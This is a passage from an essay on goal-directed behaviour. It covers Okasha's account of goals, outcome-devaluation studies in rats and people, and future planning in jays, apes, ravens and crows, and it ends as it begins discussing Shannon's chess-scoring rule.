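| Self-maintenance | No | No | No | Yes, or only a function | Only if reproduction counts |
| A represented end | No | Arguably | Depends on its design | No sign of one | Possibly |

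Most of these accounts could be wrong, so their disagreement doesn't prove that there is no single property to find. But Okasha's doubt that goal-directed processes form a natural kind suggests another explanation for the disagreement. Psychologists have found that people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none, and scientists and philosophers may do this too. If that is why a firefly's mating display, a tadpole's change into a frog and the immune system's production of T cells seem alike, we are projecting goals onto these processes.

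Okasha can accept the obvious objection that *E. coli* makes 523 of every 1,000 moves up the gradient whether or not anyone is watching, because the projection concerns how we group such regularities together. Similarly, the stars in a constellation and the distances between them are real, but the stars form a group only from where we stand. Scientists may still have reason to talk about goals, since Okasha leaves open the possibility that such talk is useful even when it isn't literally true. This is close to Daniel Dennett's view that ascribing a goal is justified when it helps to predict behaviour.

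Okasha thinks that goal-directedness can be an objective property only if goal-directed processes share some internal feature. The best candidate, in his view, is a represented goal, which need not be conscious. This would explain why human action counts as goal-directed along with the other cases, even though people often pursue their aims erratically or give up. It would also explain how a salmon can head for a stream that no longer exists.

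On this proposal, however, a tadpole's growth counts as goal-directed only if something in the tadpole represents the adult frog. The most likely candidate is its genome, but the claim that genes represent the features they help to produce is more controversial than the claim that brain states represent the world. If genes don't represent those features, the proposal implies that the growth of an embryo, one of the standard examples of a goal-directed process, isn't goal-directed.

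The thermostat, however, seems to qualify, because its dial position stands for 20°C and the device compares that setting with the temperature of the room. In *E. coli*, the resting activity of the receptors is just the level at which two enzymes' rates balance, and no known state of the cell stands for food. By this standard, a thermostat would have a goal but a living bacterium would not.

One could reply that the dial represents 20°C only for the people who set it, but this reply needs an explanation of what makes a state represent something for the system itself. Barandiaran and Rama describe teleosemantics, a family of theories that base representation on biological function. Very roughly, a state represents something if its function is to correspond to that thing, so it is in error when it doesn't. Most of these theories define function by natural selection, while Barandiaran and Rama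 would define it by self-maintenance. Either way, Okasha's proposal would then depend on one of the accounts it was meant to improve on.

The salmon is still the strongest candidate of the five for having a real goal. Biologists think that young salmon learn the smell of their home stream and that adults use it to find their way back. The memory lasts even if the stream disappears, so it can help explain why a salmon would try to return to a stream that no longer exists. The memory might represent the stream as the place to reach, or it might only store a smell that makes the fish turn upstream whenever it meets it. We couldn't tell which from the fish's route alone.

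## Rats: acting because of an expected outcome

A rat that presses a lever for food raises the same problem as the salmon. It may press because it expects food and wants it, or the sight of the lever may trigger pressing because food has followed pressing in the past. With rats, psychologists can change the value of the food after the animal has learned to press and see whether the pressing changes too.

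The second explanation is older. In the 1890s the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in "puzzle boxes" that opened when the cat pulled a string or pressed a lever. At first the cats clawed and bit at everything, but they escaped faster over repeated trials. According to Blaisdell's *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* (2017), Thorndike concluded that the cats did not understand how their actions opened the box. Under his law of effect, a satisfying result strengthens the link between a situation and an action, but the animal learns nothing about the result itself. A response learned this way is a habit, and the animal does not need to represent a goal to perform it.

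Edward Tolman thought animals also learn what to expect. In 1930 Tolman and Honzik ran rats through a maze of 15 linked junctions. One group found no food at the end for the first ten days and kept entering many dead ends. They found food on the eleventh day, and on the twelfth they made about as few errors as rats that had found food every day. A single reward could hardly have strengthened the right turn at every junction, so the rats had probably learned the layout before they had much reason to use it.

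Anthony Dickinson later proposed two criteria, which Okasha discusses, for telling goal-directed actions from habits. A goal-directed action must change when the animal no longer wants the outcome, and also when the action no longer causes it.

### Devaluing the outcome

Psychologists test the first criterion by *outcome devaluation*. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. They then gave half the rats an aversion to the food they had pressed for, by pairing it with a mild poison that made them feel sick. They gave the other half, the control group, an aversion to the second food. When the rats could press the lever again, but no food came, those with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the control group.

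The rats learned to press while the food was still good, so under the law of effect both groups should have had an equally strong tendency to press. The aversion to the food developed away from the lever, so no rat ever felt sick after pressing. Illness alone can't explain the difference, because the control group had also been sick.

The final test has to be done without food because even a habit would weaken if pressing produced something nasty. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* reports an example in rats that had earlier received amphetamine, which speeds up habit formation. Rats with an aversion to the food pressed as much as the others while no food came. When pressing produced food again, the rats with the aversion that had not received a further drug pressed less than those without it.

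In 1985 Colwill and Rescorla trained rats to press a lever for one reward and pull a chain for another, using sugar water and food pellets. They then devalued one of the rewards. The rats did less of the action that had earned it, but no less of the other. Balleine and Dickinson found a similar result without poison, by letting rats eat one of two flavoured foods freely for an hour before the test. The rats must therefore have learned which action led to which food, because an aversion that made them less willing to work in general would have reduced both actions.

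However, Blaisdell notes that in most cases devaluation reduces pressing only if the rat tastes the food again after the sickness. Apparently a rat has to eat the food again to learn that it has become unpleasant, and does not work this out from having been sick.

### Changing what the action causes

Dickinson's second criterion concerns the *contingency* between action and outcome, meaning how far the outcome depends on the action. Experimenters can weaken it by giving the reward for free. When Colwill and Rescorla gave rats one of two rewards for free, the rats did less of the action that earned that reward, but the other action was unaffected.

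A harsher method is to cancel the food whenever the animal responds. In 1979 Peter Holland sounded a tone before delivering food to a tray, but withheld the food if the rat approached the tray during the tone. The rats came to approach it anyway, although they lost food by doing so. Their approach was insensitive to its effect, even though an observer who saw only a rat hurrying to a food tray would naturally describe it as trying to get food. Blaisdell classes the approach as a Pavlovian response, which a signal for food elicits whether or not responding helps the animal get the food.

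Unlike devaluation tests, contingency tests continue to give the animal rewards, so it can learn from them during the test. This is a weakness, because an animal with no knowledge of causes might gradually stop pressing once waiting had started to bring more rewards.

### How an action becomes a habit

Devaluing the food can reduce a rat's lever pressing early in training but not later. In 1982 Adams reported that devaluation reduced pressing in rats that had made 100 rewarded presses, but not in rats that had made 500. Some early experiments, including some of Adams's, found no devaluation effect, which Blaisdell attributes to the rats not having tasted the food again after it was devalued. But that would not explain why Adams's two groups differed.

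Rats can also ignore devaluation early in training. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (2017), rats were sensitive to devaluation after 16 training sessions and insensitive after 31, as expected, but they were also insensitive after 2 and after 8. A rat tested that early may not yet have learned what the lever produces, so failing the test is not proof of a habit.

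Dickinson argued in 1985 that long training creates habits because the animal stops experiencing a correlation between how much it presses and how much food it gets. A well-trained rat presses at a steady rate, so it rarely finds out what would happen if it pressed less. The correlation is also weak when food becomes available only at intervals, since pressing twice as fast earns hardly any more. Dickinson pointed out that such schedules produce habits even after limited training.

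Bouton (2021) offers a different explanation in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*: animals pay less attention to what they are doing once the reward is predictable. Bouton's team trained rats to press only during a 30-second tone, and the rats earned food in about half the tones. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, devaluation still reduced their pressing, whereas rats that can press throughout a long session may form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. Rats that could earn food in every tone did form a habit, even though they had no more rewarded presses than the rats that earned food in half the tones.

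These results are hard to reconcile with Dickinson's explanation, because both groups earned food by pressing during the tone and none by pressing outside it, which should have kept pressing and earning correlated. But predictability doesn't fully explain habit formation either. When the signal was the lever itself sliding into the box, rats formed habits whether or not the reward was predictable. Bouton also reports that unexpected rewards or a change of surroundings can make a habit goal-directed again, so the rat presumably keeps its knowledge of the outcome while acting out of habit.

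### The search for the training effect in people

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the same change in people. Their 31 participants spent one or three days pressing keys to earn two kinds of snack, then ate one kind until they wanted no more of it. Afterwards, those trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while those trained for three days kept pressing.

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to produce habits by longer training and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Pressing to protect that wrist fell by 74% on average, compared with 2% for the other, and students with 33 practice trials per signal did not differ reliably in this from students with two. Two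 of the other experiments followed Tricomi's procedure closely. In one of them, participants made an average of 1,897 presses in one day or 8,642 over three, and both groups adjusted equally well when they no longer wanted a snack.

Two later attempts, by Pool and colleagues and by Gera and colleagues, also found no effect of training. But most participants in both training groups hardly changed their pressing after devaluation. Both teams concluded that one day on the task is enough to create habits.

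Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that the snacks had not really lost their value, because a participant who is full may still want to earn sweets to eat later. They therefore used money, and devalued one of the two rewards by making it a loss. Among 107 students, longer training again made no significant difference to the effect of devaluation. A statistical analysis placed 71 of them in a group that adjusted their behaviour strongly. This group contained 40 of the 52 students with long training but only 31 of the 55 with short training. The other 36 mostly adjusted a little, and tended to rate the devalued outcome as less unpleasant. Some of what looks like habit is therefore probably people pursuing something they still want, but this may not account for all of it, since the correlation between the ratings and the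 behaviour was only about 0.32.

Contingency tests have not produced the effect either. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, trained people to press keys for coins. During training, pressing in a given second brought coins with a probability of 0.6, and not pressing brought nothing. In the test, pressing still brought coins with a probability of 0.6, but not pressing now brought them with a probability of 0.9. Contingency, usually measured as the probability of coins after pressing minus the probability after not pressing, therefore fell from 0.6 to −0.3. In the first of three experiments, participants had practised one response for 24 two-minute blocks and another for six. Pressing fell from about 90% of the available seconds to 38% for the more practised response, and from 88% to 36% for the less practised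 one. None of the experiments showed that extra practice made people slower to adapt.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think that people do form habits but can usually override them when they have time to think. As evidence, they cite experiments in which participants made habitual responses when they had to answer very quickly, but not when they had longer. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports an effect of overtraining from an analysis that concentrated on fast responses. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) attributes the difficulty of showing habits in people to laboratory conditions, since everyday habits take weeks or months to form and people acquire them in familiar places. In rats, by contrast, the basic devaluation method still gives clear results. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026)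 found that mice with limited training pressed less for a flavoured drink after drinking it freely for 45 minutes.

### Cached and computed values

Models of learning explain the two kinds of behaviour by two ways of estimating what an action is worth. In standard models, as Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, explain, the value of an option is the total reward that an agent can expect to follow from it. A *cached value* is a stored estimate of this, learned from past rewards. Each time the animal acts, it corrects the estimate by some fraction a of the error:

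new value = old value + a × (reward − old value)

A *computed value* is one that the animal works out when it has to choose. For this it needs a world model, which predicts what the action will bring, and the present worth of that outcome:

value of pressing = chance that pressing brings food × present worth of the food

Suppose every press brings a pellet worth 10. After long training, the computed and cached values of pressing are both 10. Sickness then reduces the pellet's worth to 0, which the rat learns by tasting one. The computed value of pressing is now 1 × 0 = 0, although the rat has not touched the lever since. The cached value is still 10, because only pressing can change it. If a is 0.1, the first press without food lowers the cached value to 9, the second lowers it to 8.1, and after ten it is about 3.5.

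A control rat that still likes pellets would have the same cached values as the other rat throughout the test, since its presses bring nothing either. If cached values control pressing, the two rats should press equally. If computed values control it, the value of pressing starts at 10 for the control rat and 0 for the other. Delivering pellets during the test would spoil the comparison, because the control rat's cached value would stay at 10 while the other rat's fell, so even pure habits would produce a difference.

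Computed values are more accurate than cached ones when circumstances change, but they take time to work out. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) treats the choice between the two methods as a trade-off between accuracy and time. The model was tested on a simulated rat that had to press a lever and then go to the food tray for a reward, which changed from 1 to −1 when the food was poisoned. On this view, habits take over after long training because the cached values have become reliable, so there is little to gain from recomputing them.

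A rat needs a very small world model for the devaluation test. The model only has to include the fact that pressing brings a certain food. The test gives no evidence that the rat can plan several steps ahead.

### Brain damage that separates the two

Damage to different parts of a rat's brain can remove one kind of control and leave the other. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, near the front of the brain, or the dorsomedial striatum, deeper in the brain, keep pressing for devalued food even after little training. Rats with damage to the infralimbic cortex or the dorsolateral striatum stay sensitive to the food's value even after training that would normally produce a habit. These results fit Bouton's description of habit formation as a shift of control from the first pair of regions to the second. They also support the idea that a habit suppresses knowledge of the outcome without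 erasing it.

An animal that meets one of Dickinson's two criteria may not meet the other. According to Molinero and colleagues, rats with damage to structures of the hippocampus can become insensitive to changes in contingency while remaining sensitive to devaluation.

### Goals that combine with knowledge

In the devaluation test, a rat combines two things it learned separately, that pressing brings a certain food and that this food is now unpleasant. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, suggest that combining knowledge in this way may be the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. In their account, a goal is a representation that steers behaviour towards whatever is likely to achieve it. For example, a runner whose goal is to avoid injury will start stretching after learning that it helps, without needing a reward for each stretch. A desire, by contrast, may have no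 effect on behaviour, and a habit may persist when it no longer makes sense.

Goals also combine, and Abel and Ho show that this is different from combining behaviours. If a rat wants a large cheese straight ahead and a small blue one to the left, its best route bends left. If it wants the large cheese and a small pink one to the right, its best route bends right. Averaging the two routes would take it straight to the large cheese, missing both small ones. To get all three, the rat has to combine the goals first and then find a route.

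Computer models usually represent a goal by rewards, numbers whose total the agent tries to maximize. Abel and Ho report a proof that some goals cannot be expressed this way if each reward depends only on the agent's latest situation. For example, a rat might pass through two rooms, each with a left and a right lever, with the goal of pressing the lever on the same side in both. For left-left to have a larger total reward than left-right, the left lever in the second room must give a larger reward than the right one. But for right-right to have a larger total than right-left, the right lever must give the larger reward. Both conditions can hold only if the reward in the second room depends on what the rat did in the first.

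Amir and colleagues doubt that an animal's goals and knowledge are as separate as this account suggests. They propose that goals determine which differences an animal represents, so a hungry rat could treat two routes as the same if both were equally likely to lead to food. This may be true of some knowledge, but Tolman and Honzik's rats seem to have learned the way through the maze before there was any food at the end.

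### Do these results show that rats have goals?

In 1982 the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that only a creature with language can have beliefs and desires, which would exclude rats. Very roughly, to believe something one must understand that one could be wrong, and he thought this understanding comes only from communicating with others. Lever experiments could not refute this argument, because it doesn't depend on how cleverly animals behave. But an animal can have a represented goal without any idea of being wrong, so someone could accept Davidson's conclusion about belief and still accept that rats have represented goals.

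The ethologist David McFarland went further and denied that even human behaviour is goal-directed. He thought natural selection had given us the false belief that we and others act for goals. Okasha suggests that McFarland took this view because he rejected mental representation in general, which he could not reconcile with neuroscience. McFarland's followers would still have to explain why sickness in one place selectively reduces an action in another. Their explanation would need to include something in the rat's brain that links each action to a particular food and that food to its current value, and it is hard to see how this would differ from a representation of the outcome. Okasha adds that if representations do cause much of human behaviour, our evolutionary and neural similarities to other animals are a good reason to expect the same in some of them.

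Peter Carruthers, and separately Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, object that Dickinson's causal criterion is too strict, and Okasha agrees. An animal might act on something like a desire for food and something like a belief about where the food is, without being able to learn what would happen if it acted differently. Okasha would count behaviour as goal-directed when it is too flexible and complex to feasibly explain without beliefs and desires, though he admits that this criterion is vaguer.

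In the amphetamine experiment, rats with an aversion to the food went to the food tray less often, even while they continued to press the lever out of habit, so going to the tray passes the devaluation test. Yet Holland's rats kept approaching the tray even when doing so cancelled the food. Carruthers could say that these rats wanted food, believed it would be in the tray and misunderstood the effect of going there. Dickinson could answer that the expectation of food drew them to the tray, but that they did not go there *in order to* get it.

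## Mammals and birds: planning for later needs

A rat that stops pressing a lever for spoiled food has to predict only one result of one action, and it acts on what it wants now. Planning can go further in two ways. An animal may link several steps, some of which bring no reward by themselves, such as using a stick to get a stone that will release food. It may also prepare for a need it does not have yet, as people do when they shop for the week's food while they are full.

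The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis is that only humans can prepare for a need they do not yet feel. On this view, a hungry chimpanzee could plan a route to a fig tree, but a well-fed one could not set food aside for tomorrow. A squirrel that buries nuts in autumn doesn't refute the hypothesis, because selection could have favoured burying nuts whether or not squirrels foresee the winter. Researchers therefore look for preparations that neither an inherited routine nor past rewards would explain.

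### Scrub jays and tomorrow's breakfast

In 2007 Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and colleagues taught eight western scrub jays, birds that hide surplus food, that one room reliably provided breakfast and another did not. During training the birds got only powdered food in the evening, which they could not hide. Then one evening they unexpectedly got whole food. According to *Time in mind*, a recent review, they hid an average of about 16.3 items in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other. Each jay was tested on only one evening, so it could not have learned this preference from the results of hiding food in either room.

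*Episodic memory in animals?* (Zentall, 2025) describes a second experiment, in which one compartment offered jays peanuts for breakfast and the other offered kibble. The jays hid more kibble where they would get peanuts and more peanuts where they would get kibble. This is harder to explain as a tendency to put food wherever they have been hungry.

Even this result may not require a jay to think about the next morning. Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, simulated birds whose tendency to hide a food in a particular place slowly grows when they are hungry for that food and the place is available. A jay that has gone hungry in one room would later hide more food in it. The rule could also explain the second experiment, because a bird that has just eaten peanuts wants fewer peanuts but still wants kibble.

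Brea and colleagues tested their model on 28 published experiments, 11 of them about planning. It did at least as well as a rival model in which birds replayed stored sequences of events before deciding where to hide food. This result seriously challenges the original interpretation, and Clayton co-wrote both papers. But the team fitted the model to each experiment separately, and no single set of parameters captured the differences between experiments. Because the model was so flexible, its success shows only that jays could manage without foresight, not that they do.

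*Dimensions of corvid consciousness* reports that the breakfast result did not replicate in Canada jays. Brea and colleagues note that this attempt used only six birds. In their simulations, about half of the experiments with the usual small samples reproduced the original levels of statistical significance, compared with 85–90% of those with ten times as many birds. The failure may therefore reflect chance or a real difference between the species.

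The strict form of the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis concerns future desires, and the evidence for it is also mixed. According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis objected that scrub jays had not preferred to store the food that would become more desirable later. But experiments that fed Eurasian jays one food until they tired of it suggest that these birds can store what they will want later, even when they want something else now. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* reports that squirrel monkeys passed a test of this kind, while rats and rhesus macaques appeared to fail.

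### Apes and ravens that save tools

Apes don't normally hide food for later, so testing whether they save tools avoids the concern that they are just following an inherited routine. Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call ran such a test in *Apes save tools for future use* (2006). They taught five bonobos and five orangutans to use a tool to get food from an apparatus, then blocked the apparatus and offered them two suitable tools and six unsuitable ones. The apes then had to go to a waiting room, and keepers removed any tools left behind. An hour later the apes could return, but they could get the food only if they had taken a suitable tool and brought it back.

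They succeeded about 30% of the time, according to Live Science's *In the Tool Shed, Apes Plan Ahead*. An ape picking a tool at random would choose the right one 25% of the time, but it would have no reason to carry the tool out and back, which success also required. Individuals differed greatly. When Mulcahy and Call extended the delay to 14 hours, an orangutan named Dokana returned with the right tool seven times and a bonobo named Kuno eight times, in about a dozen trials each.

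*Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (Kabadayi and Osvath, 2017) reports similar tests on five captive ravens, four in each version. In one version, the ravens learned to open a box by dropping a stone into it. In the other, they learned to trade a person a token for food. Later, with the box or the person out of sight, each raven chose between the useful object and three useless ones.

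| Test | Result with the stone | Result with the token |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute delay | Chosen and used in 79% of trials | Chosen 143 times out of 144; 78% of chosen tokens exchanged |
| 17-hour delay | Chosen and used in 89% of trials | Chosen and exchanged in 96% of trials |
| 15-minute delay, with a small treat also on offer | Chosen in 74% of trials | Chosen in 73% of trials |
| Almost no delay, with the same treat on offer | Chosen and used in every trial | Chosen and exchanged in every trial |

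Kabadayi and Osvath gave two reasons to think this was more than habit. All the ravens chose the useful object on their first trial, before they could have learned that saving it would bring a reward. They also chose it more often when the reward would come sooner. If they had valued the object for itself, the delay should not have mattered.

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, showed that a learning model with no foresight could produce much of this behaviour. The model extends the rule for cached values, in which an animal corrects a stored value a little after each experience. In Lind's version, an action can gain value by leading to a situation that has itself become valuable:

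new value = old value + a × (reward + value of the next situation − old value)

Suppose a is 0.2, the food is worth 6 and all stored values start at zero. The first time a raven opens the box, the value of being at the box rises to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The second time, taking the stone leads to a situation worth 1.2, so the value of taking the stone rises to 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. After enough repetitions, both values approach 6. A raven that later sees the stone beside a treat worth 2 will usually take the stone. Under Lind's choice rule, the odds are e⁶ to e², or about 55 to 1. The bird is only choosing the option with the higher stored value, even though it appears to resist temptation for the sake of a later reward.

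This explains the ravens' success on their first trials, since they had already exchanged the token for food 35 times in training. Lind also explains why the ravens did best when there was almost no delay. Every choice of the useful object could then lead straight to food, whereas in the earlier tests the food came only later, after a separate step. The simulated ravens likewise did best without a delay. In the token version, however, the simulated ravens almost never took the treat, while the real ones took it in about 27% of trials.

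Lind's model fits the ape results less well. In a final experiment, Mulcahy and Call rewarded new apes for bringing a tool back but did not let them use it. If apes saved tools only because they associated them with food, these apes should have done well too, but they brought the right tool in only 2 of 16 trials, fewer than Lind's simulation predicted. Lind replies that the link between the tool and the reward was unclear and the delay was longer, which would also make an association harder to learn. With so few animals, it is hard to say which explanation is right.

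*Great apes can defer exchange*, which Osvath co-wrote in 2013, before the raven study, accepted a version of the associative explanation. Apes might pick an object because it had often earned them rewards, and later hand it over because they remembered having it. In *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly*, a reply to critics of the raven study, Osvath and Kabadayi (2018) defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures that the animal cannot currently perceive, in areas for which evolution has not prepared it. Lind notes that the learning model satisfies this definition, even though it cannot simulate different outcomes. The model does not plan under the stricter definition, which requires an animal to evaluate predicted results, and the raven experiments do not settle whether ravens do.

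A variant of the devaluation test could help settle this. After training, experimenters could make the food in the box unattractive, then offer the stone without letting the ravens open the box again first. Birds that predicted the food should leave the stone, while birds that relied on the stone's stored value should still take it.

The ravens and apes also probably wanted the food when they chose the tool. If so, they were preparing for a later opportunity rather than a later need, and their success provides little evidence about the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. Zentall nevertheless counts both experiments as evidence against it. *Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory* stresses that a proper test must rule out a present desire for the reward.

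### Crows that choose the right tool for a particular task

Researchers from both sides of the dispute, including Clayton and Suddendorf, together designed a stricter test, reported in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020). Crows first learned to use three tools, each with its own apparatus. In the test, a crow saw one apparatus for a minute. Five minutes later, in another compartment, it chose between a stick, a stone, a hook, a ball and a piece of apple. Ten minutes after that, it could return to the apparatus. All three tools had earned food before, but the stick was the most closely associated with food during training, so a crow that took whichever object had the highest stored value should have picked the stick.

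Only four of the nine crows completed the training. Three of them then chose correctly in 9, 7 and 7 of 10 trials, and the fourth in 3. Guessing would give about 2 correct choices. Children under five choose at random in a similar test, even though they remember which problem they saw.

This is better evidence than the raven study, but Boeckle and colleagues accept that they cannot completely rule out association. A crow may have learned "stone" as the response to one apparatus and "hook" as the response to another, and remembered the apparatus for five minutes. They suggest destroying the apparatus in front of the crow before it chooses. If the crow chooses tools because it foresees using them, it should then take the apple instead.

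Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019), in *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, tested whether crows can link several steps. A crow might have to use a stick to pull a stone out of a tube, then drop the stone into a box to release meat. Screens hid each stage from the others, and a second apparatus contained a tool that would not help. In the hardest version, the experimenters mixed in trials where the crow already had the stone it needed and should go straight to the meat, ignoring the tools on the way. Four of eight crows mastered this version, after 25 to 69 trials.

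Gruber and colleagues seem to overstate their results when they call them conclusive evidence that crows plan several steps ahead. Over dozens of trials, a crow could have learned which first move goes with which arrangement. In another experiment, three crows immediately did well at a new problem, taking a stick to a tube that held a stone and ignoring a stone that the stick could not release. But to pass, they only had to remember where the tube was and know that sticks work on tubes. They did not have to plan as far as getting the meat. None of them reached the same standard within 20 trials on the corresponding problem that began with a stone.

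### Sequences in the rat's hippocampus

Researchers may never be able to tell a prediction from a well-trained association by behaviour alone, so some have looked for predictions in the brain. A rat's hippocampus contains *place cells*, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular spot. When the rat pauses, these cells sometimes fire in rapid sequence, as if the rat were moving along a path.

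In 2013 Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster recorded from many of these cells at once while rats searched an open arena with 36 food wells. One well was "home" for the day, and the rats alternated between finding food at a random well and returning home. Before a rat set off for home, the sequences often traced a path from its position to the home well, and they resembled the route it then took. This happened even when the rat had not made that journey before, so the cells were not just repeating a past trip.

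A sequence can also lead somewhere the rat does not want to go. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* describes rats that received a mild shock in one part of a track. When they later approached that part, their place cells fired in a sequence running from their current position to the shock zone, and the rats stayed away. We would expect this if the sequences let a rat evaluate an option before choosing, but also if approaching the place merely revived a memory of it.

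Later experiments make it doubtful that the sequences guide the choice. In 2019 Alyssa Carey, Youki Tanaka and Matthijs van der Meer let rats choose between food and water on a maze, making them hungry on some days and thirsty on others. The rats tended to choose what they lacked, but the sequences more often represented the path to the other reward. Anna Gillespie, Loren Frank and colleagues reported in 2021 that the sequences before a choice did not match it. They more often represented places where the rat had found food earlier or that it had not visited for some time. The team concluded that the sequences help to store memories and do not directly guide the next action.

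In 2012 Shantanu Jadhav, Frank and colleagues disrupted the bursts of hippocampal activity in which the sequences occur, and rats became worse at a task that required them to remember where they had just been. The hippocampus evidently does something useful during these bursts, but interfering with them has not settled the question, because the method disrupts both memories and plans.

In 2025 Caitlin Mallory, John Widloski and Foster proposed that fatigue in cells could explain some of the apparent foresight. For about three seconds after a rat stopped, the sequences avoided the path it had just taken, and sequences about the past became more common later in the pause. In their model, the avoidance occurs because cells that have just fired are temporarily harder to activate. Sequences that avoid the path just taken will often point towards where the rat goes next, whether or not it is planning.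 Fatigue alone would not explain why the sequences Pfeiffer and Foster recorded led to the home well in particular, so both memory and planning remain possible functions.

### A spider's detour

*Portia*, a hunting spider that takes long detours to its prey, is a hard case for any test based on behaviour. On the account Okasha takes from Barrett, the spider needs only a visual rule. As it looks around, its gaze follows horizontal lines and turns back at gaps, so it ends up looking at a route without gaps and sets off towards it.

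Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson reported evidence against this explanation in 2016. They placed spiders from 15 related spider-eating species on a tower from which the spiders could see two boxes, only one of which contained prey. To reach a box without getting wet, a spider had to climb down and take one of two walkways. It could no longer see the prey once it left the tower, and it sometimes had to walk past the start of the wrong walkway to reach the right one. All 15 species chose the right walkway more often than the wrong one.

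A rule that depends only on what the spider sees at each moment can't explain this, since the prey was out of sight when the spider chose. But the rule could explain how the spider picked a route from the tower, if the spider then remembered where that route began. In that case the spider would compare routes by looking along them, without imagining walking them. It would still be heading for an intermediate place because that place leads to prey, something no bacterium can do.

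### What people add

People also divide long tasks into parts, which greatly reduces the computation needed for planning. Suppose a journey takes six steps, with three options at each. There are 3⁶ = 729 possible sequences. If the traveller first decides to cross a certain bridge halfway, there are only 27 sequences to consider before the bridge and 27 after it, 54 in all. However, the traveller may miss the best route, because it may not use the bridge.

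Carlos Correa, Mark Ho and colleagues proposed in 2023 that people choose subgoals by balancing this saving against the quality of the resulting plan. They asked 806 people to find their way around 30 small networks and report which places they used as subgoals. The answers fitted this proposal better than two rival theories, but they best fitted a simpler rule of choosing places that lie on many of the shortest routes between other places, like the bridge. Correa and colleagues argue that people may use this rule because it usually gives nearly the same subgoals with less effort.

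Getting the stone was also a subgoal for the crows, but the experimenters had trained them on each part of the task. The people in Correa and colleagues' study had to find useful intermediate points themselves.

Human planning also involves intentions, which the philosopher Michael Bratman argued are more than strong desires in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Someone who intends to fly to Rome on Friday treats the matter as settled unless something important changes. Her intention gives her new problems to solve, such as how to get to the airport, and rules out conflicting options, such as lunch in Paris that day, without her having to compare them with Rome again.

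Bratman argued that such persistence is useful because people have limited time to think and need to coordinate with others and with their own later actions. It can also be a fault when someone sticks to a plan that no longer makes sense. None of the animal experiments was designed to detect such intentions. A raven that keeps a stone overnight might be committed to using it, or might find it just as attractive the next morning. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter could offer a second useful object that the raven can't use if it uses the first, and see whether the earlier choice affects the later one.

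### Does depth in time mark the difference?

The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed in 2018 that minds begin where a system's model of the world has "temporal thickness" or "counterfactual depth", which lets the system infer the consequences of actions it might take. He was writing mainly about consciousness, but the idea also suggests a way to distinguish planning from simpler goal-directed behavior. *E. coli* compares the last few seconds with the seconds before them, without predicting anything, while a person can work out what would happen over the next ten years if she changed career.

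Acting on something far in the future is not enough to count as planning, however. A sunflower's clock prepares the plant for dawn many hours ahead, but the plant does not predict the effects of different movements. Lind's simulated ravens choose an object that will bring food 17 hours later, although nothing in the model represents those hours. Conversely, a rat would be planning if it compared what it would find down each arm of a junction, even if it looked only two seconds ahead.

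The counterfactual half of Friston's proposal is more useful because it concerns what a system can predict about actions it has not taken. A better measure of depth would be the number of its own steps a system can predict before it chooses, however long those steps take. Devaluation tests show that rats can predict at least one step. Gruber and colleagues' hardest problem would require crows to predict two or three, unless they learned a separate response for each arrangement.

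## Chess and Go programs: searching for a win

Researchers can read the code that a conventional chess program uses to make predictions, whereas they have to infer a crow's or a rat's predictions from its behaviour or from recordings of its brain cells. The program can search many moves ahead, and its goal is contained in a rule that scores each position.

### The scoring rule

The mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how to write a chess program before any computer had played a full game. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), he chose chess partly because its goal, checkmate, is sharply defined.

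Some games have a perfect scoring rule. In Nim, players take turns removing matches from piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. A player can judge a position by writing the size of each pile in binary, one above the other. If every column contains an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against perfect play. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 matches give 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so the player about to move will lose. A machine that uses this rule can play perfectly by looking one move ahead, and Westinghouse built such a machine.

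Nobody knows a rule like this for chess. In principle, a computer could follow every line of play to the end of the game and work backwards. But a player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, and 40 moves by each side give about 10¹²⁰. Shannon calculated that a machine examining a million lines a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

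The program therefore has to stop after a few moves and estimate how good the resulting positions are. Slightly simplified, Shannon's example of a scoring rule first adds up points for each side:

points = 200K + 9Q + 5R + 3(B + N) + P − 0.5W + 0.1M

K, Q, R, B, N and P are the numbers of the side's kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. W counts its doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are weaknesses, and M is the number of moves available to it. The score of the position is White's points minus Black's. Shannon gave the king 200 points so that checkmate would outweigh everything else combined.

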